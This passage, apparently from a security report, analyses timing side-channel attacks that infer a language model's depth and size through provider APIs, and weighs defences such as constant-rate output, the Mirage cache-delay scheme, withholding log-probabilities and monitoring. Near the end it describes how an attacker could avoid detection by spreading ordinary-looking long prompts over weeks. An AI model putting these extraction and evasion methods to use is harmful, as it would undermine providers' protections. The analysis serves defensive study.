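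A second problem with prediction is that the predicted times can themselves reveal the architecture. Zhang and colleagues let the predicted time depend on public information, which here includes prompt length, since the customer wrote the prompt. If the provider based its predictions on the model's own past response times, they would rise with prompt length just as the real times do, and the attacker could read the slope from them. To hide the architecture, the provider has to choose the schedule without reference to the model, which means returning to a common curve and its drawbacks.

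### Defences built to protect users' text

Most work on timing defences for language models is meant to keep customers' conversations private. Carlini and Nasr, who identified conversation topics from the timing of encrypted packets, suggest sending output at a constant rate. The server sends an empty message when no token is ready, and when several are ready, it sends one and holds the rest. Sending every 10 milliseconds added almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. Sending every 80 milliseconds kept the extra traffic below 10% but added 4 to 13 milliseconds of delay per token.

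This stops an eavesdropper who can't read the messages, but a paying customer can read them and see when the first real token arrives. A constant rate would hide the model's natural output speed, making size estimates like Erdil's harder, but the customer could still see how prefill time grows.

The February 2026 Schneier on Security post *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a related study, Whisper Leak. The study identified the topics of encrypted conversations with 28 models from packet sizes and timing. Random padding, grouping tokens and injecting extra packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. Providers worked with the researchers on initial countermeasures, so companies will change how they send responses when customers' privacy is at stake.

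The most developed timing defence is *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, November 2026), which aims to stop the theft of prompts through a shared cache, an attack Song and colleagues had demonstrated, while keeping the cache shared. To recover a secret, an attacker has to try many different continuations of the same opening text. Mirage counts the new continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. It lets the first through at normal speed, but if a second follows quickly, it delays later responses so that a prompt found in the cache takes as long as one that isn't. It delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release the next few in a telltale burst.

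The guarantee holds only if Mirage recognizes the sensitive opening and connects all the guesses to it, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more than the first delay does, and the delays for cached and uncached prompts are almost indistinguishable. Under these conditions, the information leaked per guess can't exceed the remaining difference between the two sets of delays. Yan and Zhang trained a classifier to look for that difference and estimated a leak of at most 0.06 bits per guess, or about 17 guesses for each bit.

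That estimate depends on how well the classifier performs. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and doubling the 0.03 excess gives 0.06 bits. In another test in the same paper, classifiers that also used the gaps between tokens scored up to 0.63 on a 14-billion-parameter model. By the same conversion, that would be 0.26 bits, or about four guesses per bit. The attacks still failed, with Song and colleagues' method recovering 92% of the target tokens from the same model without a defence and 0.2% with Mirage.

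Mirage barely slows responses for ordinary customers. On public prompts, the median time to first token was 55.2 milliseconds, compared with 54.4 without it, an increase of 1.5%. Separate caches for each customer increased the median by 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model. Requests that continue a sensitive opening during an attack get slower, from about 150 to 418 milliseconds on Llama 3 8B. The chips don't do any extra work, because the delay happens at the gateway.

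None of this hides the model's size. An attacker measuring depth sends new text each time to avoid the cache, so Mirage doesn't need to delay the responses. Even if it did, it would delay them to match the time of an ordinary uncached prefill. Yan and Zhang estimate that time as a + bL, where L here means the prompt length, a is the fixed overhead and b is the extra prefill time per token. They then add a margin for slow responses. The padded times therefore rise with prompt length slightly faster than the model's normal times.

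Mirage also benefits from protecting long secrets. The Mirage paper notes that one guess reveals little, while a private document contains a lot of information. Depth, by contrast, is a 7-bit secret that stays the same across requests. Even with a limit of 0.06 bits per request, 2,400 requests could leak up to 144 bits, so the limit would not protect it.

### Defences that leave the clock alone

Withholding log-probabilities, as OpenAI already does for its strongest models, blocks the width stage of NightVision. The timing slope still gives the product of depth and width, and an attacker can estimate each one by assuming a typical ratio between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the width is 128 times the number of layers. Under that ratio, dividing the product by 128 and taking the square root gives the depth. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this gives √(100,352 ÷ 128) = 28 layers, the correct number. For Qwen3-30B-A3B,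 it gives 28 layers, but the model has 48. Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes the attacker's estimate less reliable, but it takes a useful feature away from developers.

Removing the server-side timing fields that Gu and colleagues found in many APIs would have little downside for the provider. Attackers would have to time responses themselves, and developers would lose a convenient way to tell whether the network or the service caused a slow response.

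Monitoring would work far better against the width stage than against the timing stage:

| | Width stage | Timing stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 10⁷ (about 5 × 10⁷ for the full procedure on Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Requests | Up to 20 billion | About 2,500 |
| Prompt | Five random characters, sent up to a million times | Thousands of tokens of repeated text |
| Answer | One token, at the highest temperature | One token |

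Hardly any legitimate customer would send the same five meaningless characters a million times. A provider could detect that pattern with a simple counter, and ordinary rate limits would stretch the requests over years. By contrast, a law firm might send ten million tokens in a day, as 500 documents of 20,000 tokens each.

The timing requests look odd if the attacker follows the published procedure, with its repeated passage and one-token answers, though software that sorts documents into categories also asks for one-token answers. The attacker could instead send real documents of varying lengths over several weeks, ask for ordinary answers, and record only when the first token arrived. A detector would have little to find, and blocking everyone who sent many long prompts would mostly block legitimate customers.

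In 2018, Duddu and colleagues reviewed defences that monitor queries or suppress output scores and similarly concluded that none of them helps against timing attacks. A timing attack repeats the same measurement, so the number of queries it needs doesn't grow with the model, whereas copying a model from its answers requires new information from each query and more queries for larger models.

The provider could also refuse long prompts, since a short context window makes the squared term hard to measure. Few companies would do that to hide their layer count, because customers pay for long contexts.

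### Whether hiding it is worth the trouble

As of December 2026, no provider appears to have said publicly whether it disguises response times to protect a model's architecture. OpenAI and Google responded to Carlini and colleagues' logit-bias attack by restricting features that some customers used, which suggests that companies care about keeping the architecture secret. But that attack could also recover part of a model's weights, which are worth more to a competitor than the model's depth.

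Slowing every answer would hurt a provider much more than removing a rarely used setting. Providers compete on speed, and OpenAI presents lower latency as a benefit of its newer serving system. Delays also add up when software calls a model repeatedly. A coding agent that makes 100 calls in a row would take 50 seconds longer if each response were delayed by half a second. Customers would notice the slowdown, and companies that compare providers would publish it.

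In return, the provider would protect a fairly small secret. A competitor who learned that a model has 90 layers would still need the data, training methods and computing power to build one like it. The parameter count is more sensitive because of what it suggests about costs, but a delay can't hide it from people who estimate size from the text of the answers.
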